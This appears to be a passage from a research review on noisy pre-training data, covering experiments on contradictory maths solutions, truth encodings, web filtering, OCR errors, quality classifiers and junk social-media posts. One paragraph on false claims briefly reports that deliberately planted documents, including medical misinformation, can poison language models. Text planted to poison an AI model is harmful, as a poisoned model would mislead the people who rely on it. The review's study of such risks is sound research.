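- *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reported up to 33% faster training with addresses. It removed them near the end of training so that the finished model would work without them.
- *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched an ordinary one trained on 100 billion. Quality scores and topic labels did not speed up training.
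- *Beyond URLs* (2025) got a similar speed-up from more finely graded quality scores, but combining these with addresses gave no further benefit.

Labels can also have a drawback. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that labels improved performance on long prompts but not on short ones. A model that usually gets a label has less need to learn to infer the type of document from a few words. These experiments measured how much labels help in general and did not test how well they protect a model from a known amount of junk.

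### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

The junk biographies didn't contradict the useful ones, but in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models on text that contradicts itself. The main corpus contains 5,000 maths problems, each with one right solution and one wrong one. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, whose right answer is 2x + 15.

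In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contain random errors. A slip in the last step might give 2x + 11. In another version, all wrong solutions to a given type of problem follow the same false rule. One rule multiplies only the first term in the brackets, so that 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 and the final answer is 2x + 5.

Right and wrong solutions are equally common, so a model that simply matches the corpus gives half its probability to the right solution and half to the wrong ones. Krestnikov therefore measures

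share = P(right) / [P(right) + P(all possible wrong solutions)],

where the wrong solutions are all those that the error-making program could have produced. A share of 50% means no preference.

A more common test compares the right solution with a single wrong one and counts how often the model gives the right one a higher probability. This exaggerates the preference when errors vary. Suppose a slip can lead to five different wrong answers, and a model matches the corpus exactly:

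| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2x + 15 (right) | 50% |
| 2x + 11 | 10% |
| 2x + 13 | 10% |
| 2x + 16 | 10% |
| 2x + 19 | 10% |
| 10x + 15 | 10% |

The model scores 100% when compared on one wrong answer at a time, because the right answer is five times as likely as any of them. But the wrong answers together are just as likely as the right one. With a consistent rule there is only one wrong answer, so the comparison covers all the probability given to wrong answers.

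Pairwise accuracy also exaggerates the preference in the real results. With random errors, an 86-million-parameter model preferred the right solution in 87.4% of pairs, but the right solution's share against all possible errors was 59.0%. The preference was therefore 9 points above chance, rather than the 37 suggested by the pairwise figure. With a consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%, or 49.3% on problems where both solutions were the same length. A second corpus, in which each problem appeared with only one solution, gave shares of 59.4% with random errors and 50.1% with a consistent rule.

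The share could reach 59% even though training rewards a model for matching the true 50%, because training would do little to correct an error of that size. If the share were 59% on every problem, the extra loss would be only about 0.016 nats per solution.

Whether errors are random or consistent also affects what the models write. When solving problems themselves, the model trained with random errors got 52.8% right and the one trained with consistent errors got 35.5%. Some of this gap could arise without any preference for the truth, because when wrong answers vary, the right one can be the most likely single answer even if the model gives more than half its probability to errors.

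### When errors outnumber right solutions

Krestnikov also trained models on several different random errors for each right solution:

| Wrong solutions per right one | Share with no preference | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

Models still preferred the correct solution when inconsistent errors outnumbered it four to one. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, models preferred whichever kind of solution was more common in the training data. A 3.5-million-parameter model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

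The preference for right solutions over random errors did not appear in every model. On the main corpus, models with 26 million parameters or fewer gave the right solution less than a 50% share. However, the smallest model gave it only a 64% share even after training on a corpus with no errors, so its poor maths could have hidden a small preference.

In another experiment, Krestnikov tested models on problems that were not in their training data. The share was 45.5% for an 86-million-parameter model similar to GPT-2 and 51.2% for one with 413 million parameters. A model about the same size as the larger one, but with the newer Qwen3 design, reached 56.8%. The effect may therefore depend on architecture as well as size.

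### Failed tests of the compression theory

The paper's title comes from the idea that models favour whatever is easiest to compress. Correct maths follows a few compact rules, so it takes less space to describe than random errors, which follow none. If this explains why models favour correct maths, making a false system more complicated should strengthen that preference.

In one of Krestnikov's two tests, the corpus used several false rules, selected at random. When the number of rules rose from 2 to 10, the model preferred the right solution in 90.1% of pairs, up from 79.1%, but the right solution's share against all possible errors fell from 47.8% to 38.7%.

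In the other experiment, the false rule used 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored numbers. At 86 million parameters, the share against the one error used in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8%. The share against all possible errors was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, so it did not rise either. The apparent support for the theory came from spreading the wrong answers over more possibilities.

In the latest version of the paper, Krestnikov withdraws three claims: that the preference grows as the false system gets more complicated, that it appears at every model size, and that consistent errors do better than correct solutions. The last result turned out to be an effect of solution length. Krestnikov now treats compression as the motivation for the experiments, not as a mechanism they have measured.

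The false rule with a single stored number is consistent and gives only one wrong answer per problem, yet the right answer had a share of 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter model and 62.6% in the smallest. Making an error consistent therefore doesn't always stop a model from favoring the right answer, and Krestnikov leaves open which properties of a rule matter.

### Errors that a model can predict

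Another experiment kept the same set of possible wrong answers but varied how one was chosen for each problem. In one version, the wrong answer was the correct product plus one of ten fixed offsets, and the last digit of a number in the problem determined which one. If a last digit of 3 meant adding 7, for example, the wrong answer to 23 × 14 would be 329 instead of 322. Other versions made the choice harder to predict. The table shows the right answer's share, where 50% again means no preference.

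| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| From the last digit of one number | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| From the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% | – |
| From the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% | – |
| From the sum of all the numbers | 54.8% | 54.6% |

Wrong answers determined by the sum of all the numbers follow a rule just as strict as those determined by a single last digit, but no model learned the sum rule, and the results were about the same as with random errors. The results seem to depend on whether a model can predict the error, not on whether the error follows a rule.

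The model gave the right answer 43.4% of the probability, which was still more than it gave the wrong answer that the rule selected. Between those two answers alone, the right one had 65.1%. Together, the figures imply that the model gave roughly 23% to the selected wrong answer and 33% to other wrong answers. It had learned the rule only partly. It may also have been less sure of the arithmetic, and Krestnikov's saved results are not enough to distinguish that from a shift towards the false rule.

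Models also learned consistent errors in ordinary prose about as readily as the truth. Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, using the same replacement for a name throughout the corpus, and the models preferred the true paragraph in only 46 to 49% of pairs. With random replacements the figure was 70 to 72%, but this is not evidence of a preference for truth. A typical paragraph had eight altered names and therefore so many possible false versions that a model with no such preference would have chosen the true paragraph in nearly every comparison.

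### How a model can infer that a passage is truthful

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that false statements tend to occur near other false statements. If so, a model can predict the rest of a passage better by tracking whether its earlier statements were true.

The evidence from real text is limited. In a collection of news articles, annotators had labelled 2.1% of events as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An event would count as false if an article accurately reported that it did not take place, so the result may show only that such denials tend to appear in the same articles.

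To study the idea more directly, they trained small models on artificial sequences of four tokens, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Both answers are right in true sequences and random in false ones, so a wrong first answer means that the second will be random too. This knowledge can reduce the loss on the second answer by up to 0.69 nats when half the sequences are true, but by only 0.056 nats when 99% are true.

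Even when only 1% of training sequences were false, a one-layer model learned to distinguish them from true ones. It memorised the right answers within 1,000 training batches, but at first it also predicted them confidently in false sequences. After about 7,500 batches, its internal state began to separate true and false sequences clearly enough for a linear classifier to tell them apart. Around the same time, the model became less confident about the second answer when the first was wrong. When there were no false sequences in training, the fully trained model never developed this separation.

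A simplified version of the model suggests how this works. After reading "France", the model produces a signal for the answer it has memorised, "Paris". If the next token is "Paris", that token's own signal partly cancels the memorised one. If it is "Rome", the signals don't cancel, and the list of numbers that represents the passage has a larger overall magnitude. The model then rescales the list to a standard magnitude, which shrinks the signal for the next answer more after a false statement than after a true one and so makes the prediction less certain.

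Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B on facts about which languages people speak. Putting two false sentences before a statement, instead of two true ones, made the right answer about 4.6 times less likely. Shifting the model's internal state towards its average state for true sentences generally made the right answer more likely again.

If false statements mostly occur together, a model may be able to learn from unreliable pages without applying their claims elsewhere. But it would also learn to continue a false passage with more falsehoods. In the artificial experiment, "true" meant the most common answer in the training data, so a false claim that is more common than the truth would count as true.

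Large models may not have one stable signal for truth. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes recent work arguing that some internal signals for truth apply broadly while others apply only to particular subjects. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), Wen, Wu and colleagues gave OLMo 3 models examples of obviously true and false claims, then asked them to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. At different points in pre-training, the same model switched back and forth between judging claims by whether they were true and by whether they merely sounded true.

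### False claims in training text

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models can repeat factual errors from their training data, although later training reduces some of them, such as common misconceptions. Mohri and colleagues argue that directly harmful falsehoods are fairly rare in Common Crawl. They searched for pages related to exam questions and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the right answer. They found an average of 2.80 supporting pages and 0.23 contradicting pages for medical genetics questions, and 2.03 and 0.14 for astronomy questions.

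This was a small check on academic subjects, and people may spread far more false claims about other topics. It also counted the wrong pages without checking whether they made the same mistake. Krestnikov's results suggest that ten pages with the same false answer could do more harm than ten with different false answers.

Someone who plants false text can make it consistent, so experiments with random noise don't measure this risk. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that nearly the same number of planted documents could compromise models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) found that even a small amount of planted medical misinformation could make a model harmful.

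## Noise as it occurs on the web

Nobody knows exactly how much of a web crawl is noise, but the amount that automatic filters remove gives a rough idea. Mohri and colleagues applied five filters to their 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl:

| Filter | Pages it removes | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a classifier doesn't recognise as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Pages with too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
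| Stop words | Pages with fewer than two uses of words such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that fail any of these tests or several similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | All of those, plus duplicates and pages that a quality classifier scores low | 2.1% |

These figures overstate the amount of noise. A good French newspaper article fails the English test and probably the stop-word test, but it is noise only to someone who wants an English corpus.

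Corpora in other languages can be much noisier. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit of multilingual datasets in which many had less than 50% usable text and 15 sources had none.

### Duplicates, listings and garbled letters

Even when a duplicate is a good document, it does harm by using up training time and putting test text into the training data. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, looked for duplicates in a corpus of Polish publications from 1800 to 1918, most of them scanned periodicals from the Internet Archive. Near-identical copies made up 0.225% of the text, which is low for a training corpus. Some were newspaper issues that libraries had catalogued under several identifiers.

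Partial copies were more common. After removing the duplicates, Kocur set aside 2,944 documents for testing and found that about 6% of them shared at least half their content with the training text.

Listings and boilerplate are fluent or at least orderly, but they teach a model little that it can use elsewhere. Guo and colleagues give two examples from FineWeb, a public web corpus that its makers had already filtered. One page lists the address and codes of a bank branch in Rajasthan, followed by a line about credit scores. Another is a template for booking a casino in Sheffield, with unrelated boilerplate in several languages at the end. Both pages are closer to Allen-Zhu and Li's junk biographies, which use a fixed template to present facts that are rarely repeated, than to random tokens.

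A program that reads a page with the wrong character set turns the letter "é" into "Ã©". If another program repeats the mistake, the result is "ÃƒÂ©". In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found strings of such characters among the rarest tokens in Dolma, a large public training corpus.

### Scanning errors

Books and newspapers reach the web through optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns images of pages into text. In the legible parts of a sample that Kocur corrected by hand, 0.68% of characters were wrong. If those errors were spread evenly, they would affect about one six-letter word in 25. But 45% of the sampled passages were too damaged to correct. Scanning damage is thus concentrated in some passages, unlike random tokens that a program scatters evenly.

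A scanning error can also produce a false statement in otherwise normal text. In one encyclopedia, the software misread the year 1289 as 1989. A model can't recognise such an error, or a wrong capital city, from the form of the text.

Automatic checks miss some garbled text and also flag good text. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, describes scoring documents by how garbled they looked and then reading some of them. Of 20 flagged documents, 12 were garbled. Of ten scanned documents that passed, three had lines from two-column pages mixed together. The score also flagged 29% of a collection of readable classical Tamil texts, because their old vocabulary was missing from a word list based on the modern web.

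Cleaning can remove useful text too. Kocur's program dropped lines in which fewer than 55% of the words were alphabetic. These lines contained 52% of all the digits in the text, so the cleaned corpus has far fewer tables and price lists than the original publications.

### The same text with and without scanning errors

Researchers can pair a scanned book with a clean copy of the same text, which rarely exists for a web page. They can then train one model on the scanned version and another on a careful transcription, so that topic, style and factual content stay the same and only the scanning errors differ.

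*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter language model trained only on text from before 1931. Its developers compared training on standard OCR text with training on human transcriptions. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the OCR text gave only 30% of the performance of the transcriptions with the same computing power. Cleaning the OCR text with simple pattern-matching rules raised this to 70%.

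A percentage of "performance" is vague and can't be compared directly with the rises in loss in the experiments with artificial noise. But a 70% drop is large, and it suggests that ordinary scanning damage can hurt a model badly, even though most of the experiments with separate random sequences found only small effects. The recovery with simple rules suggests that much of the damage was regular enough for a program to find.

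*An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models* (2022) used the same design earlier, with small models and corpora in several languages.

Researchers can also simulate scanning errors. *Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing* (2026) simulated them at set levels, from 10% of words and 2.5% of characters wrong to 60% of words and 17.5% of characters. The paper considers anything beyond 20% of words and 5% of characters to be heavy damage. It used these errors to test a method for matching different copies of a text, not to train language models, but the same levels could be used in a pre-training experiment. Training models on real scans, simulated scans and transcriptions of the same books would show how much of the harm from real scanning errors the simulation reproduces.

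### Whether hard to predict means noisy

Guo and colleagues wanted to know whether their first stage of training on random recurrent networks would also help with real web noise. To separate noisier pages from cleaner ones, they sorted 3 million FineWeb documents by average loss per token under OpenLLaMA-3B-v2, a 3-billion-parameter reference model from a different family than the one they were training. The third with the lowest loss became the clean set, and the third with the highest became the noisy set. They took about 660 million tokens from each set and left out the middle third.

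The recurrent first stage lowered validation loss on both sets, more so on the noisy one. The bracket language had little effect on either. Guo and colleagues chart these losses but do not list the values.

The larger gain on the noisy set matches the result with random sequences, but it is hard to tell how much of it is due to noise. By design, the two sets differ in how predictable their text is, and many things besides noise can make a page unpredictable, such as an unusual subject or many names. A short page also tends to have a higher average loss than a long one, because a larger share of its tokens come before the model has much context. The reference model was trained on RefinedWeb, which comes from the same public crawl as FineWeb, so some of the pages it scored may have been in its training data.

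Some noise is also very easy to predict. Suppose a page repeats the same ten-token line 50 times. If the reference model's loss is 4 nats per token on the first copy and 0.05 on the others, the average is

(4 + 49 × 0.05) / 50 = 0.13 nats.

That loss is far lower than any normal article's, so the page would go into the clean set. Seo and colleagues cite earlier findings that perplexity filtering often misclassifies repetitive noise as valid text. The filters they tested therefore remove documents from both ends of the perplexity ranking.

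They propose a filter that doesn't need a language model. It counts how often each token occurs in the whole corpus, then computes two numbers for each document:

- the average of ln p over its tokens, where p is a token's share of the corpus
- the standard deviation of p over its tokens

Normal prose mixes very common words such as "the" with rarer ones in fairly stable proportions, so its average and standard deviation usually fall close to the corpus medians. The filter removes the documents furthest from those medians. Pages full of line breaks have too high an average, and pages of special characters have too low an average. Lists of nouns with few function words stand out by their standard deviation.

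A filter based on average token frequency and one based on perplexity each removed 10% of the documents, but only about half of the documents they removed were the same. Those removed only by the perplexity filter often looked like normal sentences but were meaningless. Models trained on the frequency-filtered data had the best average score on 20 benchmarks. Frequency filtering took 15 minutes for 6 billion tokens, compared with 216 GPU hours for perplexity filtering.

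The method also shows that whether text is noise can depend on the rest of the corpus. Seo and colleagues mixed Chinese Wikipedia articles into English text and counted how many were among the 10% of documents with the most extreme averages. When the Chinese text was 1% of the size of the English text, nearly all the articles were in that group. Above 20%, the share fell to about 10%, the same as for documents chosen at random. The articles were equally good in both cases. Seo and colleagues argue that a model can't learn Chinese from a tiny amount of text, which makes that text noise in practice, but can learn it from a larger amount.

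### Training on the whole crawl

Mohri and colleagues avoided deciding which pages were noise by training models on the unfiltered sample and on what remained after each of the five filters, then comparing the lowest loss each corpus could give. Two of their three test sets, C4 and the educational web pages, are themselves filtered, which should favour the filtered corpora.

The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than when trained with any of the first four filters, and longer training seemed unlikely to change that. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text had the lowest loss, 3.37 nats.

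The RefinedWeb filter leaves about 87 million of the sample's 670 million tokens, so training for 11 billion tokens requires about 126 passes over them, compared with 16 over the whole sample. The DCLM-Baseline filter leaves only about 14 million. To check whether this shortage explained the filter's poor result, Mohri and colleagues increased the filtered set to 100 million tokens, but the unfiltered sample still gave better results in the end.

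The result shows that the rejected pages helped a large model that would otherwise have repeated the same text many times. The noise in those pages may still have been harmful, since the benefit could have come from good text that the filters had rejected by mistake or because it was in another language. Removing only the true noise might have lowered the loss further.

The advantage also takes more training to appear as the corpus grows. For it to appear over the RefinedWeb filter, the 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through an unfiltered sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Fifteen times as much text therefore required about 150 times as much training. An 80-million-parameter model never caught up on the largest sample.

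### The projection to 10³⁰ operations

From these crossing points, Mohri and colleagues estimated how much computing power it would take for all 240 trillion tokens of their version of Common Crawl to beat the RefinedWeb filter. Training takes roughly

C = 6 × parameters × training tokens

floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). They fitted one curve that assumes 600 training tokens per parameter and another that assumes four passes through the corpus. Both put the crossing near 10³⁰ operations. The paper estimates the largest recent pre-training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶, which is 2,000 times less, and cites a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

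The two estimates agree on the total but imply very different model sizes. At 10³⁰ operations, 600 tokens per parameter means about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes through the crawl, while four passes means about 170 trillion parameters. The projection is also for a corpus 24,000 times larger than the largest one tested.

A small random sample also leaves out most duplication, one of the main kinds of web noise. The 670-million-token sample contains about one in every 360,000 tokens of the full crawl. If a sampled page has one exact copy elsewhere in the crawl, that copy has about the same one-in-360,000 chance of being in the sample. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that duplicates are probably much more common in the full crawl, but they don't expect this to change the general conclusion.

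They still expect filtering to matter whenever computing power is limited, which describes every training run so far.

### When a filter helps with facts

An appendix to the same paper gives a simple condition for when filtering improves a model's answer to a factual question. Suppose a share P of the relevant training text supports the right answer and the model gives that answer probability P. A filter keeps a share c of the text with the right answer and a share w of the text with wrong answers. The loss on the right answer then falls by

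−ln(P + (1 − P) × w/c).

The filter helps only if w is less than c, meaning that it removes a larger share of the wrong text than of the correct text. The total amount it removes doesn't matter.

In Mohri and colleagues' searches on medical genetics, P, the share of pages that were right, was about 92%. A perfect filter would lower the loss by 0.08 nats. A filter that kept 4% of the wrong pages and 2% of the right ones would raise the loss by 0.07 nats. If half the pages were wrong, a perfect filter would lower the loss by 0.69 nats.

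The formula assumes that a model only counts similar examples. Real models can also use other signs of reliability, such as the site a page comes from.

### What a quality classifier selects

Many developers filter web text with a classifier that compares it with a small set of good documents. It gives each document a score that ideally equals

s = p_good / (p_good + p_web),

where p_good is how common such a document is in the good set and p_web is how common it is in the crawl. Developers then keep the documents with the highest scores.

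The classifier gives the highest scores to documents that are rare in the crawl relative to the good set, which aren't necessarily the most typical of the good set. Suppose encyclopedia articles make up 2% of the good set and 4% of the crawl, while worked science problems make up 1% and 0.1%. The articles score 0.33 and the problems 0.91, although the articles are twice as common in the good set.

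Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, found signs of this in models with 350 million parameters. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on school science questions. But with most of the good sets they tried, it eventually raised the models' loss on the good set itself, sometimes above the loss of a model trained on unfiltered text. They also built a good set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it answered 50.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 53.8% for a model trained on web text chosen to resemble it.

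They conclude that filtering works mainly by removing bad text. But Gao (2021) had already found, in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, that very aggressive filtering made a GPT-like model worse on a wide range of tasks. Gao suggested that a filter's score stops being a good guide to quality when developers select too strongly for it.

### Shuffled documents against low-scoring pages

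Nait Saada and colleagues also compared artificial noise with real text of varying quality. They made a series of corpora in which each document had a set chance of having all its tokens shuffled. They trained a model on each corpus and tested every model on every corpus, then repeated the training and testing with web text that the classifier had ranked.

With shuffled documents, training on a cleaner corpus usually gave a lower loss even on a dirtier one. For example, a model trained on text with 20% of documents shuffled might predict a half-shuffled corpus better than a model trained on that corpus. One likely reason is that a model can learn much more from normal documents than from shuffled ones, so extra training on normal text lowers the total loss more. The main exception was the corpus with no shuffled documents. A model that has never seen shuffled text probably makes confident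 but badly wrong predictions about it, and a few examples may be enough to correct this.

The pattern did not appear with classifier scores. Models trained on high-scoring text didn't generally predict low-scoring text better than models trained on low-scoring text. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect similarity in style and subject. A corpus with more low-scoring pages therefore differs in style and subject, whereas one with more shuffled pages is only noisier.

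This is the most direct comparison of artificial noise and ranked web text among these experiments, and the two behaved differently. But the classifier's examples of good text were from OpenOrca, a collection of AI-written answers to instructions, so a well-written local news report could score low simply because it doesn't resemble them. The result is therefore better evidence about this way of measuring quality than about how models respond to spam or garbled pages.

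### Junk posts in finished models

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* measured how controlled amounts of Twitter posts affected already trained models. Posts counted as junk under its popularity rule if they were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, replies and shares, while control posts were longer than 100 tokens and had no likes, replies or shares. Under the content rule, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts into junk and high-quality ones, and its choices agreed with human judgements 76% of the time.

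Each training set contained 1.22 million tokens, and the models went through it three times. They then had a short round of instruction training, in which models practise answering requests. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, where the first column is for a model that had only the instruction training:

| Test | No posts | Popularity rule, control | Popularity rule, junk | Content rule, control | Content rule, junk |
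|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions with written reasoning (% correct) | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| Finding information in long texts (score) | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 | 93.8 | 86.2 |
| Compliance with harmful requests (risk score) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |

Under the popularity rule, accuracy on the science questions fell steadily as the share of junk rose. Under the content rule, a mixture with 80% junk did as well as one with none, and only the all-junk set lowered accuracy. The control posts also changed the model, and they account for nearly all of the rise in compliance with harmful requests under the content rule.

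The junk posts chosen by the popularity rule were also much shorter than the control posts, which by itself could make a model worse with long texts. When the researchers varied only length, the score on long texts fell by 16.9 points and accuracy on science questions by 10.0 points. When they varied only popularity, the two measures fell by 13.7 and 16.6 points respectively. Popularity therefore seems to matter too, but popular posts may also differ in subject and tone.

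The model gave most of its wrong answers without any reasoning first, which it may have learned from short posts. But pointing out the errors and asking the model to try again restored its accuracy only when a stronger model wrote the criticism. Ten times as much instruction training still left the model 17 points below the original on science questions.

Ordinary pre-training would mix the same posts with other text from the start, whereas here they were nearly the last thing the model trained on.

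### Exact doses or realistic text

Researchers can control exactly how much artificial noise they add and where, but they can't separate web noise from a page's other properties. The hard and easy thirds of FineWeb also differ in subject, style, repetition and probably accuracy, so researchers can't tell which difference mattered by comparing them.

Older work on translation shows how much the choice of artificial noise can matter. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Belinkov and Bisk found that training on swapped and substituted letters did not protect against real misspellings, whereas Karpukhin and colleagues found that training on a wider mix of errors did. In *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Khayrallah and Koehn imitated five kinds of error found in translated web text. The most harmful was leaving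 sentences untranslated, which taught the system to copy its input, a problem that random tokens would not have revealed.

Image researchers have found a way to test real labelling errors at controlled rates. For *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2020), Jiang and colleagues collected images from web searches, had people identify the wrongly labelled ones, and added those to clean datasets. These real errors harmed image classifiers much less than the same number of random labels did. One likely reason is that a wrong search result is often related to the search term.

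The same method could work for language models. People could label several kinds of web noise by hand, and researchers could then add each kind to a clean corpus at rates of 5, 10 and 20%. The labelling would be expensive, and annotators might disagree about whether a casino listing is noise, but the experiment would let researchers compare the effects of boilerplate and random tokens directly.

### Predictions checked on real text

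Researchers have checked some of the findings from artificial noise on real text, at least indirectly:

| Finding with artificial noise | Check on real text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models cope better with junk in separate documents | Unfiltered crawl against five filters (Mohri and colleagues) | Agrees, though the rejected pages were not all junk |
| Training on recurrent networks first helps more when the corpus is noisier | Easy and hard thirds of FineWeb (Guo and colleagues) | Agrees, if hard pages are noisier |
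| Training on cleaner text also helps with dirtier text | Web text ranked by a classifier (Nait Saada and colleagues) | Disagrees |
| Noise made of few different tokens can disrupt training | Repetitive passages removed from OLMo 2's training data | Partly agrees, as sudden spikes became rarer |
| Practice on artificial misspellings helps with real ones | Translation of misspelled text (Karpukhin and colleagues) | Agrees for misspellings, with little effect on Reddit posts |

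None of these checks tests an exact number, such as how much of the harm comes from displaced text. Researchers could test that fairly easily by training one model on a mixture of easy and hard FineWeb pages, and another on the easy pages alone for correspondingly fewer steps. If the two had the same loss on clean text, the hard pages would have done no harm beyond taking up space. Predictions about hedging are more difficult to check because they depend on how often noise interrupts normal text, and someone would have to mark those interruptions by hand.
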